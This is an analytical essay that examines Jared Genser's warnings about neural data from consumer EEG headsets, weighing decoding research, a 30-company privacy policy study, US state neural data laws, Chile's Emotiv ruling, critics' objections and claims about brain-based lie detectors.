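Genser's strongest reason for acting now is the 100 million hours of recordings that he says Muse, the maker of the meditation headband, has collected. At 5 to 50 megabytes an hour, the recordings would take up 500 to 5,000 terabytes. The total is probably near the lower end, because Muse headbands typically have four EEG electrodes and produce about 7 megabytes an hour at 256 readings a second and two bytes a reading. The archive would then fit on a few dozen large hard drives, so storage costs give the company little reason to delete it.

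His other figure, "gigabytes to terabytes", makes sense for a company's archive but not for one customer. Even at 50 megabytes an hour, a customer would have to meditate for 20,000 hours to produce a terabyte.

The meaning of "1 to 2%" is also unclear. Genser gives no source for it, and the EEG researchers he relies on report how well a program did at a task, not what share of a recording it decoded. Measuring that share would require knowing how much there is to decode, and much of any EEG recording is noise. He can't mean a share of the file either, because even a perfect transcript of someone's inner speech would be about 1% of the data or less. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text, which is about 1% of a 5-megabyte recording and 0.1% of a 50-megabyte one. The figure is best read as a claim that EEG may contain more than anyone can currently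 decode.

That more modest claim is reasonable, because recordings can be kept until software improves, and more training data clearly helps. Sato's program picked the right clip only 2.5% of the time after training on about 10 hours of EEG, compared with 48.5% after 175 hours, and its accuracy was still rising. Jain found no levelling off either. The Muse archive is more than half a million times as long as Sato's recordings. Pooling data from different people can also help. It allowed Inoue and colleagues to raise word recognition for a speech-impaired patient from 13.2% to 54.5%.

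But those programs all learned from recordings labeled with the correct answers. Sato had the audio, and Jain knew which word was on the screen. Muse can record when someone meditated, but not what they were thinking. Jain argues that nobody can collect brain recordings paired with a person's spontaneous inner monologue. Asking people what they are thinking would interrupt the thought.

A company could pay new volunteers to wear the same headband and silently recite known sentences, then run the resulting decoder on the old files. That decoder would have to work on different people, on different days, and on unplanned thoughts. Measurements by Zhang, Bao and colleagues suggest how difficult this would be. On one of their measures of similarity, recordings of the same person on different days scored 17.7% when the sentences differed and 18.3% when they matched. Recordings made close together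 in time scored over 21% whether or not the sentences matched, so timing affected the score about six times as much as the words did.

They estimate that EEG-to-text would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence, 40 times what they collected, to approach the quality of machine translation. They used 128 electrodes, compared with four on a Muse headset. Many of Muse's customers were also presumably meditating and trying not to think in words, which would leave less language to decode.

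If someone did publish a transcript of an old meditation session, it could easily be an invention, like the one about the House of Representatives.

Genser's comparison with early genetic tests is only partly helpful. A good DNA sample contains a person's whole genome, so better methods can later find more in it. But an EEG recording contains only the signals that reached a few electrodes through the skull during the session, and better methods can't recover the rest.

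Stored headband recordings are much more likely to reveal something about the wearers' health than to yield the transcripts of thoughts Genser warns about. Researchers can record people with and without an epilepsy diagnosis, train a program to tell them apart, and run it on old files from the same kind of headband. The program would still have to handle differences between people, but it wouldn't need a record of what anyone was thinking.

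Removing customers' names might not protect them. Genser points out that if software ever decodes the words in an anonymous recording, those words could reveal whose brain was recorded. It may be easier to identify people by the differences between brains that make words so hard to decode. In Zhang, Bao and colleagues' data, recordings of the same person on different days were more alike (about 18%) than recordings of different people (14 to 15%). The study had only two participants, so this is no more than a hint, but if it holds for large numbers of people, anyone with one named recording could search an anonymous archive for others from the same person.

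## What contracts and laws allow, and what critics say

A company can decode old recordings only if it has kept them and is free to use them. Genser's main evidence that companies have this freedom is the study he published with Stephen Damianos and Yuste in April 2024. They read the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose devices anyone could buy online.

### The 30-company study

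Genser and colleagues concluded that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Most of the documents were vague. Thirteen companies mentioned neural data, nine discussed the device but not the data, and eight had a privacy policy only for their website. Twenty companies could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances. Two implied that they sold data, four said they didn't, and 24 didn't mention selling it. Fourteen explicitly let customers delete their data, though this right often depended on where the customer lived.

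Some of the headline figures count a company as allowed to do something if its documents don't mention it. The study's figure of "over 85%" for companies that could sell data combines the two that implied sales with the 24 that never mentioned them. This is a reasonable way to read a contract, because a customer can't enforce a promise the company never made, but it isn't evidence that any of the 24 has sold a brain recording. Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only documents, and they make no claims about what the companies intend.

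Genser is less careful in interviews. He told EFF that 29 of the companies had "carte blanche" to transfer and sell the data, and that the only exception, Unicorn, left it on the customer's device. Yet four companies had promised not to sell, so even if Unicorn was one of them, the other three did not have carte blanche. At least 13 of the 29 also offered to delete data. He told Policy Prompt that the study had found 29 companies downloading and keeping "a massive amount of data". A privacy policy can't establish that, and only 11 companies answered the researchers' messages.

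The study also predates the first American neural data law. Genser says the foundation is now working with several companies on a model user agreement that would limit the use of neural data to the purpose for which the customer bought the device.

### How large the legal gap is

In the United States, how well the law protects a brain recording depends heavily on who holds it. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, protects neural data only when health plans, certain healthcare providers, data clearinghouses or their business associates create or receive it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025). HIPAA usually would not protect an EEG recording made by a meditation company, even if it would protect the same recording made by a hospital.

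Genser is right about this gap, but he exaggerates when he tells EFF that consumer devices face "no regulation of any kind". Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* in November 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data. A headset company that promised not to sell recordings and then sold them would be an obvious target. However, the FTC has to work case by case, and deception is harder to allege when a company has made no promise.

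He also says that privacy laws around the world list the data they protect and leave neural data out. But most of these laws define personal data broadly, then add a shorter list of sensitive kinds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy and the Rise of “Neurorights” in Latin America* concludes that the broad definition normally covers neural data. Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata the New Epicenter of Data Protection* makes a similar point about most countries, with the United States as the notable exception.

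California's privacy act already covered any information that a company could reasonably link to a particular consumer, which seems to include a brain recording stored under a customer's name. But the act did not originally list neural data as sensitive information. Adding it to the list still helped, because companies could otherwise dispute whether the act covered it at all.

### What the state laws changed

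Genser wants hard law, including both human rights treaties and statutes that bind companies. He told EFF that once a country ratifies a treaty such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the rights in it become enforceable there. This is misleading for the United States, which ratified the covenant in 1992 but declared its main articles "not self-executing", so people generally can't sue under them in American courts without a separate statute. Genser accepts that treaties are not enough, and the foundation has concentrated on state law.

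Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, compares the four state definitions and finds that each covers different data.

| State | In force | Data covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves that a device can process | May cover only data used to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | The same measurements, but nothing inferred from "nonneural information" | Extra protection applies only when a company infers characteristics |
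| Montana | October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology, excluding physical effects such as pupil dilation | May bind only companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the brain and spinal cord | Omits the other nerves |

A limit in Colorado's law could leave headset customers with almost no protection. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "biological data" to the state's list of sensitive data. The bill says this "includes neural data", but it defines biological data as data used, or intended for use, "for identification purposes". Victory concludes that the law protects neural data only when a company uses it to identify someone, which companies rarely do.

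Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* notes that the separate definition of neural data has no such condition. This reading seems better. The definition of biological data already mentions "neural" properties, so the sentence about neural data would add nothing if the condition still applied. The legislature's opening declaration also lists the two kinds of data separately. But the narrow reading is plausible enough for a company to defend in court.

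Genser describes neural data as "a new category of data", separate from genetic and biometric data. Colorado's law instead treats it as a kind of biological data. That label is reasonable, since nerve activity is biological, but it is why the identification condition might apply.

Montana amended its genetic privacy act, which defines the organisations it covers as those that sell genetic tests to consumers or handle genetic data. Victory suspects that legislators kept this definition by accident. If courts apply it as written, a headset company that handles no genetic data may have no duties under the law.

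Genser told EFF that companies in California must now let people see their neural data, have it deleted and stop its sale. Californians already had these rights over personal information in general. The amendment mainly adds a right to restrict neural data to uses that an average customer would expect the product to need. Spivack and Victory (2025), in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, note that the extra protection applies only when a company collects or uses the data to infer characteristics about a person.

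The California act protects only California residents, so it doesn't cover a customer in Texas. Genser also implied that companies such as Apple and Meta must extend its protections to all the neural data they gather because they are based in California. State officials handle most enforcement in both California and Colorado, and customers usually can't sue under either act. Both acts therefore fall short of the law "enforceable by citizens" that people might expect from Genser's description.

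### Would these laws stop later decoding?

Suppose a company that sold meditation headbands finds in 2030 that new software can recover words from its old recordings. It would have trouble using that software lawfully in California. The state already required companies to keep and use personal information only as needed for the original purpose, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with it. Transcribing thoughts is hardly compatible with giving feedback on meditation. Running the decoder would also count as inferring characteristics, so the amendment's extra protection would apply.

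The company could probably still keep many of the recordings until then. It might say it needs them to improve its product, and the right to delete them helps only customers who use it. It could also remove the names, because California's act does not cover properly de-identified data. But Genser warns that future software might reveal whose brain made a recording.

Colorado generally requires consent before a company processes sensitive data. But its legislators wrote that people who agree to a narrow use are "unlikely to be fully aware" of what they are sharing. A customer who agrees to a vague clause about research may have consented to more than they realise.

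A California bill came much closer to solving the problem. It would have restricted companies to using data from brain-computer interfaces for the purpose for which they collected it, and required them to delete the data once they had achieved that purpose (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 44*, 2025). That would have left far fewer old recordings to decode. The bill failed on 2 February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB44*).

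Chile has gone further than any American state. It amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and data, and former senator Guido Girardi later sued Emotiv, a San Francisco company that had sold him an EEG headset. His free licence didn't let him access his own recordings, and Emotiv kept recordings in its cloud even after customers deleted their accounts. In August 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* reports that the court also stopped sales of the headset in Chile until the company revised its privacy policies.

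Girardi had helped initiate the constitutional reform, as Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes, so the case was not an ordinary consumer complaint. Still, the ruling shows that a court can force a company to delete brain recordings before anyone has decoded thoughts from them.

### The critics

Some critics object to talk of mind reading. Victory writes that no technology can read a mind "as such", and that brain measurements give clues to what someone thinks or feels, much as a browsing history does. When TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the original wording of California's bill, it told legislators that many scientists doubt anyone will ever decode complex thoughts from brain activity.

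The weak results from EEG headsets support Victory, but TechNet's version of the argument is hard to defend after the experiments with implants. The closest Genser came to a reply was during the debate over the California bill, when he told Bloomberg Law that the risk of companies misusing brain data was "already here" (*Brain-Scanning Privacy Protections Get California Consideration*). His point doesn't depend on mind reading, because brain recordings can also reveal illnesses.

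A harder objection is that other data reveal mental states too. A company could infer that someone is afraid from their heart rate, breathing and voice, and Victory thinks these signals might reveal more than a brain recording. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) reports that Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany consider neural data too narrow a target for regulation.

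Genser partly agrees. He told Policy Prompt that legislators will need to regulate some of these other methods, and named face and eye scanning as the most sensitive. But he puts neural data first because it contains so much information and so little of it can be decoded so far. This ranking relies heavily on the forecasts of better decoding, since a camera may also detect some of what a headset can already detect, such as moods.

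The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing note given to Vermont's legislature, advises states to leave data from other sensors out of these laws. It calls such data "much less sensitive" and warns that each kind has its own industry ready to fight regulation. The second reason is tactically persuasive. Genser told EFF that a federal privacy bill had collapsed because it tried to cover about a dozen kinds of data. But a narrower law, though easier to pass, may leave companies free to learn the same things with a different sensor.

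TechNet, by contrast, complained that the definition was too broad. Moving a mouse involves nerves in the hand, so data about mouse movements might count as neural. California excludes data inferred from "nonneural information" to prevent this. Connecticut instead covers only the brain and spinal cord, which probably leaves out Meta's wristband because it picks up signals further down the arm.

José M. Muñoz, who supported Girardi's case in a brief to the court, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that rules should instead depend on what people do with the data. He expects this to protect the people whose brains are recorded without halting basic research.

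Genser favours many rules about particular uses, such as allowing fatigue monitors for truck drivers but not epilepsy screening. He also has a reason to regulate the data itself, because nobody can list in advance every future use of a stored recording. But legislators can cover unknown uses by allowing only the original use, as SB 44 would have done.

Spichak's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* describes a dispute over whether people need new rights. Genser is closer to the sceptics than the word "neurorights" suggests, because he mostly asks international bodies to interpret the existing right to privacy as including mental privacy.

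### National and international law since 2025

The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in November 2026. The MIND Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced in September 2025, would mainly direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules. It would not give headset customers the protections Genser wants. He hopes conflicting state laws will eventually lead companies to ask Congress for a common standard.

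UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding, but it recognises the problem that the foundation advises states to leave for later. According to EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), UNESCO uses the term "indirect neural data" for information from eye tracking, heart rate monitors and analysis of facial expressions.

California's legislature has taken up Genser's concern about employers. In 2026 it passed AB 1883 and sent it to the governor. HR Dive reports that the bill would ban employers from using AI tools to monitor individual workers' emotions or collect their neural data, with an exception for safety. It would cover both public and private employers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*.

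A ban has an advantage over consent, because a worker who fears losing a job can't freely refuse. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) argues that if the law treats neural data as property that can be traded, employers and insurers may start to demand it. But the safety exception might not settle Genser's truck driver example. Fatigue monitoring is clearly about safety, and an employer could say the same about screening drivers for epilepsy.

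### The lie detector

To support his forecast of an "unbeatable" lie detector, Genser told Policy Prompt about a scene from a Werner Herzog documentary. In it, Yuste wears a Kernel Flow, a cap that shines laser light through the skull, and answers "what is two plus two?" first with four and then with three. Genser says the "firing neurons look totally different" when Yuste lies.

Yuste's demonstration is poor evidence for a lie detector. The cap uses light to track oxygen in the blood, so it can't show individual neurons firing. Yuste also had nothing to lose by giving a wrong answer, and nobody to deceive. A difference in the cap's readings for his two answers might reflect the effort of saying something odd. A useful test would have to work on frightened suspects, including innocent ones, and on people trying to beat it.

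Even a very accurate lie detector could do great harm. If police used one that is right 95% of the time to test 1,000 people, ten of them guilty, it would flag nine or ten of the guilty and about 50 of the innocent. Most of the people it flagged would have told the truth.

In his 2026 report on neurotechnology in justice systems, the UN Secretary-General is more cautious than Genser about what the technology can do. The Secretary-General warns against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness", according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), a republished UN News article. He wants governments to prohibit coercive uses and require scientific validation. He also warns that recordings from gaming or wellness headsets could end up as evidence in court. State consumer privacy laws may not prevent this, since they mainly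 regulate companies.

Genser shares many of these concerns. He worries that police will pressure suspects into taking a test without a lawyer, then ask about unrelated crimes. His view is also more hopeful than the UN report's, and he suggests that courts might speed up cases for defendants who volunteer. But his calling the test "unbeatable" could lead jurors to trust a machine that still makes mistakes.

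### Where Genser has had influence

The best evidence of influence comes from California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024) names the Neurorights Foundation as the bill's sponsor, which in California means the organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it. Genser's foundation helped to change the law there, though the record does not show how much he contributed compared with his colleagues.

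The evidence for the foundation's role in Colorado and Montana is largely its own account, but that account is believable. Colorado's declaration uses several of the foundation's arguments, including the warning that people can't know how much of their data someone will later decode. The two states define neurotechnology in almost identical words, and the American Medical Association adopted that definition in 2025. The foundation says it had no part in Connecticut's bill, although it believes its work in California influenced the result.

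Yuste played a larger part than Genser in Chile's work on neurorights. The Neurorights Foundation dates Yuste's meeting with Girardi about a constitutional amendment to January 2019, roughly a year before Genser and Yuste first spoke. More recently, Genser says, he has joined an expert group advising Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime on police uses of neurotechnology, but the UN News article on the Secretary-General's report does not mention him.
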